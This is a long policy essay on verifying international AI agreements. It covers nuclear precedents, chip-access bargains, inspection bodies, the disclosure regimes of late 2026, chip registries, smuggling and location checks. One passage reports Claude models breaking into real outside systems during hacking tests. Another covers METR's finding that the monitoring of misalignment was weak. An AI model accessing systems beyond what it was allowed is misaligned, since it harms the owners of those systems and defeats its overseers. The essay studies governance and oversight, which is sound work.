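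Miller's explanation is useful for AI. A nuclear power programme gives a country skills it could use to build a bomb, but it also attracts foreign intelligence agencies and makes the country dependent on imports. Only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while thirty-one ran nuclear power stations, so a government that broke its promises risked losing its fuel supply. An enrichment plant removes that dependence. The safest thing to offer is therefore a service that the recipient must keep getting from abroad, and the most dangerous is the means to produce it at home.

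### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would found a club open to most states willing to accept its rules. Members would hold their own frontier AI developers to common safety standards. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, particularly with poorer members. All members would cooperate to keep high-risk systems from non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

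The club's power would come from the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

O'Keefe names the plan's weak points. A state could join, collect computing power or model weights, then leave and keep them. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments police them honestly, which would be hard to count on from a government that regards its leading company as a military asset. China is building its own chip industry, which would reduce what the club could withhold.

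In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz and a co-author doubt that the nuclear bargain of access in exchange for restraint would work for AI. AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is hard to say which access is safe to trade. The leader in a close race also has trouble convincing others that it will put safety ahead of speed. Denying chips to outsiders could deepen the divide between blocs and provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

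They suggest agreements about dangerous capabilities instead, such as "if-then commitments". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, published a primer on these commitments, which require a developer to have stated protections in place if its model reaches a stated capability. For instance, a company might agree that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can block that use and protect the weights from theft. In return, a party is free to continue developing until a test triggers the condition.

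If-then commitments are easier to sign than a cap because they require little until the trigger is reached, so even a sceptic who thinks the trigger is decades away can accept them. They also don't go out of date as compute thresholds do. But they depend on tests, and a developer close to a trigger has a strong incentive to test less rigorously. Two rival governments would each have to trust results from the other's laboratories. A country with no frontier developer would gain nothing from the offer, since it would be promising not to do something it cannot do anyway, and would need some other reason to join.

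### What there is to offer

The table lists the main candidates. A benefit that the giver can stop rewards restraint and also deters cheating, because a state that cheats could lose it.

| Offer | Who can give it | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The United States and its partners in the supply chain; to a lesser extent China | Future deliveries only, unless the chips need a renewable licence | Yes |
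| Cloud computing | Companies with large data centres, if their governments allow it | Yes, at once | Some, though the provider can watch for large training runs |
| Advanced models | Their developers, if their governments allow it | Online access yes, weights no | Some through online access, fully through weights |
| Shared benefits, such as medical tools or money | Any rich state or large AI company | Future payments and services only | Little |
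| Help with safety and defence | Leading developers and governments | Services yes, knowledge no | Some |
| Relief from export controls | The United States and its allies | Yes, except for goods already delivered | Yes, if it covers chips |
| Security guarantees | Militarily strong states | Yes | No |
| Reciprocal warning | Any state with large AI projects | Yes, at once | Little, if the notices leave out methods |

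Many governments want chips more than anything else on offer, but chips are also the offer most open to abuse. A state that kept 10,000 H100s after leaving an agreement could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP well within the chips' working life. Still, chips last only a few years, while the machines that make them can keep producing for much longer. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, therefore favours approving most chip sales between members and being far stricter about manufacturing equipment. This matches Kroenig's distinction between reactors and enrichment plants.

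Sellers might also keep some control over chips after delivery. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in a report (CNAS, 2024) that exported chips carry an operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence. If the buyer broke the terms, the seller could decline to renew the operating licence, and the chips would stop working or slow down. Early versions could be delivered as a software update. A determined government with good engineers might still disable the mechanism, so the report suggests making chips that at least show signs of tampering.

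Renting out computing power or models avoids much of this trouble, since the hardware and weights stay with the provider. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued for this in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023). Countries that accepted controls would get easier access to very capable models for purposes such as scientific research, and the provider could refuse help with biological weapons. Some capability would still leak through distillation.

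A more basic difficulty is that companies already sell AI access to almost anyone. Robichaud told CyberScoop that most states value the IAEA for its practical help, from radiotherapy to power plants, but he saw no clear market failure that would keep AI's benefits from spreading without an agency. Freely downloadable models make the problem worse because the best of them are only months behind the best closed models, so a country that refuses the bargain mostly just has to wait. Access would be a stronger inducement if governments restricted the most capable models, or if poor countries could not afford enough computing power to use them.

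For those countries, O'Keefe lists possible benefits including subsidised access, computing capacity reserved for inference, models adapted to local needs, training and cash. *AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) had earlier suggested applications in agriculture and medicine. Such tools are hard to turn into weapons, and they might also make governments less likely to want a frontier project of their own. CNAS (2025) recommends supporting access to applications abroad partly for that reason. O'Keefe wants recipients to help shape the package from the start, because some governments in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance fell short of what it promised.

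States could offer help with safety and defence, such as teaching another country's developers to test models, protect weights or repair flaws in critical software. This is a weak bargaining chip, because the giver usually wants the recipient to be safe anyway and would be foolish to withhold a warning about a dangerous flaw as punishment. The help also carries a risk, because a system that finds flaws in its owner's software so they can be repaired can also be used to find flaws in other people's software.

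The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, described in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), is a close precedent for export-control relief. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspection, and other governments lifted economic sanctions in return. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, according to IAEA reports, and then gradually stopped. Governments designing such bargains worry mostly that the recipient will cheat, but here a government providing the relief withdrew first. A country offered chips in exchange for closing its own chip programme would be wise to consider whether the supply would continue after the next American election.

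Relief from export controls could instead depend on the chip itself. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the US government specify in advance which protections against misuse and smuggling would earn a chip looser treatment, and let manufacturers work out how to build them. This would help with enforcement, but it would not require buyers to change their own AI policies.

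Security guarantees played a large part in nuclear non-proliferation. Kroenig found that states in a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire the bomb, in two of the three models that tested it. An ally that trusted American protection might likewise feel less need for its own frontier models. The promise transfers no technology, but it is expensive to keep and useless between adversaries. Reciprocal warning of large training runs or serious accidents suits adversaries better, with each side sending notices only as long as the other does.

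### Leaders and followers

These offers belong to two different bargains. In one, a country with advanced AI gives access to a country without it, and the recipient accepts limits it might otherwise have resisted. This works only if the recipient cannot get the same thing elsewhere on easier terms. India could use the rivalry between Washington and Moscow to seek better terms in the 1950s, and other nuclear suppliers had laxer rules than the Americans. O'Keefe expects Chinese offers with fewer conditions to compete with any US-led club. The nuclear bargain became stricter partly because the two superpowers, as Roberts notes, shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. Without some understanding between the United States and China, each would be tempted to relax its terms to win customers.

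American offers of chip access in 2025 show how far governments were from asking for restraint in AI. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers, giving some easy access to advanced chips, capping access for many and blocking China. *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* (Turkel) reports that even the NATO members Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping some form of tiers and using chips as leverage with "geopolitical swing states".

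That same month the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to keep American technology from being diverted. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. As announced, neither deal limited what the buyers could train. By contrast, in 2009 the Emirates agreed to give up making nuclear fuel in exchange for American civil nuclear cooperation. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* calls this strict condition the "Gold Standard". An equivalent deal for AI would offer chips in return for a promise not to train models above a set size, with inspections to confirm compliance.

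### Rivals near parity

Offering access is a weak incentive between countries with similar abilities, because neither wants to strengthen the other or needs much that the other would be willing to give. Each can instead offer to stop doing what the other fears. Under a matched cap on training, both sides give something up, and each gains protection from the other's next model. The cap is also easy to withdraw, since a party that catches the other cheating can resume its own training, though the cheater may have gained months by then.

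Disagreement over the order of steps can wreck such a bargain. In the 1946 talks over the Baruch Plan, the United States insisted on keeping its nine bombs until international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Each wanted the other to take the risk, and the talks collapsed. AI negotiators could reduce the problem by dividing restraint into small steps that both sides take at the same time, starting with notices and moving to limits only when both sides can check them.

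History offers little reason to expect states to accept the limits themselves. Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies the governance of new technologies, told CyberScoop that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology that they saw as very important for their security and that had no military substitute. The American-Soviet treaties that cut nuclear arsenals left both sides with plenty of warheads. A cap on frontier training would require a greater sacrifice if governments came to see the next generation of models as decisive.

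A leader that expects its advantage to last may refuse both bargains. It has no need to pay for restraint from countries it expects to leave behind, and matching restraint would throw away its lead. Suppose its leaders value a lasting advantage at 100, mutual restraint at 60, falling behind at 0 and a disaster at −100. If they think racing gives them an 85 per cent chance of lasting advantage, a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a 10 per cent chance of falling behind, racing is worth

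0.85 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 80,

and they will turn down an offer worth 60. The numbers are invented, but they show what could change the leaders' minds. If the chance of winning drops to 50 per cent and the chance of disaster stays the same, racing is worth 45. If they put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and of winning at 70, it is worth 50. In either case restraint becomes the better choice, without anyone having improved the offer.

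The calculation leaves out what rivals do when a leader pulls away. Guest (2026) warns that adversaries might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, even if the shift in power they feared was technically impossible. Guest suggests that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A leader could want such an arrangement for its own safety even if it expected to win. Rivals would have reason to doubt its promise, because the more powerful the leader became, the less it would lose by breaking it.

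## Institutions that collect and check information

A rival will not rely on a promise it cannot check, so each of these bargains needs someone to collect information, check it and report who has complied. The IAEA is the obvious model, but other forms are possible, and they would place very different obligations on the states that join. By late 2026, companies, regulators and outside evaluators were doing parts of this work for AI without any treaty.

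### Six jobs

An AI inspectorate would have to receive declarations from operators, keep them confidential, compare them with other evidence, inspect, report its findings and settle disputes. Declarations need a standard form so that staff can compare one operator's list of chips and training runs with another's, or with its own from the previous year. They also need protection, because a list of data centres is useful to competitors, thieves and military planners, and operators who expect leaks will leave things out.

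The inspectorate would compare sources to find where they disagree, as the IAEA's analysts do. Suppose an AI company declares 20,000 chips at one site, but the manufacturer's delivery records and the site's power supply both suggest 30,000. The inspectorate would then have a discrepancy to ask about before sending anyone to the site.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors need the right to visit the site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the global ban on those weapons, can launch a "challenge inspection" of a member within 12 hours of giving notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Yet no government requested one in the ban's first quarter-century. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused government can respond with an accusation of its own. An AI agreement would do better to make short-notice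 visits routine, with a yearly quota that inspectors can use without stating a suspicion.

Disputes begin when the accounts still disagree after an inspection. At the IAEA, inspectors report the facts and a board of 35 governments decides whether they amount to a breach. Inspectors therefore don't have to make a political judgement, but the process is slow. Iranian exiles exposed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, the board found a breach in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

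Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that a verification regime must catch prohibited work early enough for states to stop it before it changes the balance of power. Put as a sum,

time to detect + time to respond < time to breakout,

where breakout is the point at which the cheater has gained its advantage. Iran's enrichment was slow enough to leave room for years of diplomacy, but a large training run can be over in a month. An AI institution would therefore need a dispute procedure that runs in days, and its members would have to settle in advance what they may do if the procedure fails.

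### What each form asks of states

Two governments can set up a joint commission instead of an international organisation. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, which met in private to discuss suspected violations of their missile treaties. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had a similar commission and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Under this arrangement, each government gathers its own evidence and draws its own conclusions, and can ask the other for an explanation through the commission before raising the matter publicly.

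The members of a bilateral commission give up little, since neither has to reveal secrets to a third country or accept an outsider's verdict. But no neutral party can break a deadlock, and meetings may stop when the two sides most need them. Russia called off a meeting of the New START commission in November 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. A commission of the United States and China would also have no right to inspect data centres in other countries.

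An international agency requires much more of states, which must admit foreign inspectors, pay for a permanent staff and tolerate findings they may dislike. In return they get evidence that governments on several sides can accept, and Wasil credits the IAEA with providing such evidence on Iran. Wasil's other cases are less encouraging. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation followed. An AI agency that referred violations to the Security Council would face the same problem from the start, because the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to monitor, both hold vetoes there.

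The agency's task depends largely on whether it inspects the leading powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two regimes that tend to be confused when the IAEA is the model. Under the one they call NPT+, a small club of powers stops the technology from spreading, agrees norms for using it themselves, and compensates everyone else, for instance with access to AI services. Club members are not subject to intrusive inspection, so the task is mostly to track goods across borders, which is easier than finding out what a rival's laboratories are doing.

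Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. It requires great powers to keep non-proliferation central to their foreign policy for decades, even when a friendly state wants an exemption or an exporter wants a sale. Support can fade as the threat recedes, as it did after the Cold War, when the Western allies' strict export-control committee, CoCom, gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. NPT+ also leaves the members of the club free to race each other. The nuclear powers could agree to cuts partly because an extra warhead added little once each side was sure it could retaliate. If each new generation of AI keeps bringing a large advantage, limiting the number of competitors won't make the remaining ones careful.

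The other regime, which they call verifiable limits, also binds the leaders, and a cap on training falls under it. Its weak point, which Trager raised with CyberScoop, is that major powers have never accepted such limits on an important weapon without a substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is only an apparent exception, because its most powerful members already had nuclear weapons, which they considered more useful. They also signed it without any provision for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

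Governments could instead build a network of national bodies. Each would regulate its own country's companies, so no country would have to admit foreign inspectors, and officials would align the rules, as central bankers do with capital requirements. The United States influences aviation safety abroad by refusing entry to airlines from countries that fall short of its standards, and a group of large markets could put pressure on countries outside the network by treating AI services the same way. Companies are easier to govern than states, because a court can fine a company. However, a rival government would worry most about security work, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that national rules often exempt such work and are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments.

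The most ambitious form is an international monopoly, in which one jointly run organisation does all the most advanced development. The idea goes back to the American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which preceded the Baruch Plan and said there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection alone. Recent versions include Ian Hogarth's "island", a secure international laboratory for research on superintelligence, and the "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported. A monopoly makes violations easier to recognise because any large project elsewhere is forbidden, so inspectors don't have to work out its purpose. The joint laboratory might also deter challengers by staying far ahead of them.

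With a joint laboratory, inspectors would still have to look for forbidden projects elsewhere. The leading countries would also have to hand their best people and chips to an organisation that a rival might come to dominate, which is a larger surrender of sovereignty than any inspection. Wasil expects politics to undo the arrangement after perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

The forms can also be combined. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, long suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, founded a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They then let the IAEA inspect as well. For the United States and China, a commission is the most plausible start, because each side would have to trust only its own evidence. A neutral agency could come later, when other countries wanted assurance too.

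### Which IAEA tools could be copied first

Krawec lists 24 tools that the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, and looks for an equivalent of each, both for the development of AI models and for compute. Krawec then rates the feasibility of each equivalent on four counts: technical difficulty, whether one body could act alone or several countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing and able to use the tool, and whether it could be running within about a year. The study avoids the argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA.

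The first is a database of public information. The IAEA's software searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. An AI system estimates how relevant each item is, and analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. A version for AI could track model releases, patents, research collaborations and shipments of computing hardware. It is rated high because researchers with modest funding could build it without permission from any government or company.

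Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly or quarterly when only a yearly report is required. AI companies could similarly publish summaries of their compute use, known cases of misuse, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Many already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, but a company can stop doing so when it becomes inconvenient. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage companies to publish more.

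The mandatory hardware inventory scores low. Every data centre would send a central authority a confidential list of its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Compiling the list isn't especially hard, but no authority has the power to demand it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they mainly measure how soon work could begin. Ranking the three tools by how much their results could prove would roughly reverse the order. A collection of press reports would probably not have revealed the magnets at Tarmiya, whereas an inventory gives inspectors a number they can check by counting. The database would be most useful for deciding where to look, which makes it a sensible first tool for an inspectorate that has yet to be set up.

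### What exists in late 2026

By December 2026 outsiders could learn about the leading American developers through several channels, none of them designed to verify an international agreement.

| Channel | What outsiders see | What the company can withhold | Who can compel an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Test results, safeguards and the company's own view of the danger | Anything the law does not require | Nobody, apart from the regulators below |
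| Companies' incident reports | Incidents the company has found and chosen to describe | The same | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets and security details, in the published versions | The state's attorney general, through the courts |
| The EU's AI Act | Little directly, since most information goes to the Commission | Little from the Commission, much from the public | The European Commission |
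| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Their findings, and notice of important redactions | Confidential details, by redaction | Nobody |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Their findings, within an agreed scope | Confidential details, and it can ask for a delay | Nobody |

The first two channels depend on the company's diligence as well as its honesty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic reported three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some records, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, because it was putting together transcripts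 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to read. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

Two American states require some disclosure by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. California also requires companies to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, but the officials keep these summaries confidential. New York passed a similar law in 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

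A company is still largely free to choose what it promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the activist Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding commitments on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. The state rules may not last either, since a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of them.

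The European Union has gone furthest towards an inspectorate. Under the AI Act, a developer that wants to sell in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or of learning that it will. This is a small version of the declaration system that an international rule on advance notice would need. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, ask for access to source code, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine developers that refuse.

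These powers cover models on the European market. The Act exempts military and national-security uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own use or for its government could largely avoid the Commission's oversight. A cap on training would have to cover models kept for either use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can require limited redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each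 for a defined area of work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators who can then publish their reasoning and conclusions. Its examples of commercially sensitive material are compute and training information. An inspectorate would need the same information to enforce a cap. The company has therefore accepted that a trusted outsider may see it, though the company chose the outsider and no law requires it to continue sharing.

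METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's work on weaker terms. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It also issued an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. The IAEA similarly raises a discrepancy with a state and waits for a corrected account, but METR had no board to turn to if Anthropic had refused.

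The clearest case of an outside check adding to public knowledge came on 20 October, with METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the report, published in August with parts redacted, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the fuller internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that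 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The verdict stayed the same, but the reasons for it changed. Good training and monitoring might keep working as models improve, whereas safety that depends on a model's limited ability ends once the model gains that ability. The public could not have learned about the monitoring from Anthropic's own document. But the reviewers had only a report Anthropic had written, and would not have noticed a false figure in it. The company could also have vetoed publication but did not.

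METR went beyond reviewing documents in a later project at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there examining internal data on training compute, staffing, test scores and use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

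METR also saw how the private version of the August report differed from the public one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it said that its central estimate was just under two and that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

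Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were allowed to disclose the redactions and list, in general terms, what was missing. The IAEA also keeps most of its evidence from the public, but it answers to a board of governments that includes rivals of the inspected state, and that state does not edit the agency's conclusions. Officials in Beijing would have little reason to accept the word of an American non-profit working by invitation in an American company's offices, however careful its staff.

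Coverage is also incomplete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. An inspectorate that could inspect only volunteers would miss the developers with the most to hide.

A more basic difficulty, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with full access must rely heavily on judgement. Inspectors under a compute-based treaty would have an easier task, because they could check a claim such as "this building holds 20,000 chips" by counting. None of the channels open in December 2026 required a company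 to make such a claim to someone with the right to enter and check it.

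## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

An inspector can confirm that a declared building holds 20,000 chips without learning whether the operator left another building off its list. Inspectors can search for undeclared buildings, or they can track every chip from the factory and investigate any that go missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips. Few companies make the chips, a secret data centre may be hard to spot, and better methods of training across several sites could let a group of small data centres do the work of one large one. Some searching is still necessary, because companies sold millions of chips before anybody kept a common record of them.

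### From the wafer to the scrapyard

AI chips are made on silicon wafers, discs 30 cm across that each hold about 60 chips the size of an H100. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips. Inspectors at its factories could count wafers, but some chips on every wafer are faulty, and only the factory knows how many. A factory that made 40 good chips per wafer and reported 30 could divert a quarter of its good chips. Inspectors would have to test samples themselves and watch the factory destroy its rejects.

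Memory shipments provide a second count of AI chips. Each chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them. An H100 uses five stacks. If the three companies shipped 10 million stacks for H100s in a year and Nvidia reported making 1.8 million H100s, a million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 200,000 chips.

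The next step is packaging, in which a factory joins the processor and memory into one unit. This looks like the best place for the main count because everything that leaves the line is a finished chip, ready for a serial number. TSMC also has no competitor of similar scale in the packaging method that frontier chips use.

A registry can then track each chip in a database that lists its serial number, model, owner and location. Whoever sells, moves or installs a chip reports the change. As a separate check, Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs records for imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres could use. They cite Blue Lantern, a US programme in which officials check foreign buyers of American defence equipment before granting a licence and again after delivery.

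Once the chips are in a data centre, inspectors can compare them with the registry without checking every one. Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips on its list and has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 300 entries at random and asks to see each chip, the detection probability is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If the operator has moved only 0.1 per cent of the chips, or 20 chips, the same sample detects the move about a quarter of the time. Inspectors would also have to prevent the operator from moving chips between sites before a visit, either by sealing the racks or by visiting several sites on the same day.

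Old chips are harder to track. An operator that replaces its hardware may sell the old chips to many small buyers, who have less reason to keep the registry up to date. Reporting chips as scrapped is also a convenient way to hide their diversion. If owners retire 5 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips in a year, somebody has to confirm the destruction of about a million.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they come in whole units, so a complete registry should balance exactly. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three provide for inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, a registry relies on manufacturers to report their output honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Known factories in China are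 a bigger problem, because other countries could count their output only if China let inspectors in.

### Smuggling

American export rules already bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and the smuggling of those chips shows how well paper records work against people trying to evade them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China (Sputnik, 2026, in Chinese). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, that sum would buy some 80,000 H100s, though the true number of chips was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

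A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are smuggled in total. Court cases don't show the total either, because they cover only the smugglers who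 were caught.

In an opening statement printed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said companies get round the rules by smuggling chips, buying them through intermediaries in third countries, or renting them remotely in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Each method would defeat a registry differently. Smuggling makes the recorded location false, and buying through an intermediary makes the recorded owner false. With remote rental, both entries are correct but somebody else is using the chips.

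Smuggled chips would complicate a treaty from its first day. A Chinese declaration would be complete only if it included them, but their owners would expect confiscation or worse if they came forward. An amnesty for any chip its owner declared before a deadline would probably make the first count more accurate.

### What a location check proves

A location check remotely tests whether a chip is near its registered location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 2 ms, the signal can have covered at most 400 km round trip, so the chip is no more than 200 km away. Repeating the check from servers in other cities narrows the area. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but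 cannot make the reply arrive faster than the signal can travel.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building but usually enough to establish which country a chip is in, though it might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

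The check proves only that a device with the right key answered from somewhere in the area. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security issue, since anyone who extracted it could answer from the authorised site while the chip was used elsewhere. A missing reply proves even less, because the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or running in a secret data centre with no outside connection. Any registry therefore needs a rule for how long a chip may go without replying before inspectors visit.

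Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras straight away, but remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Remote checks are attractive because no foreigners have to enter the building, and the checks may reveal only its approximate location.

Neither method shows who is using a chip. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule on remote access (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. On the usual export-control scale, where an H100 scores nearly 16,000, that is about 760 H100s. To enforce the rule, officials need customer records as well as locations.

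Nvidia has begun to check locations itself. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is roughly one in 200 of the world's AI chips. Nvidia also plans on-site checks, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This experience is useful, but a company that profits from each sale is a poor choice of inspector for a treaty.

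By early December Congress was close to requiring such checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department set rules for following advanced AI chips after export by tracking their location or monitoring inventories, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 3 December Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. By 9 December it was in the House's final version of the bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

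According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted accepts facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip as evidence. These differ greatly in strength, since a timed signal is physical evidence and a company's statement is just another declaration. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, though never in writing.

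An American law on exported chips would give China no information about chips in the United States, so a treaty would need the same checks in both countries.
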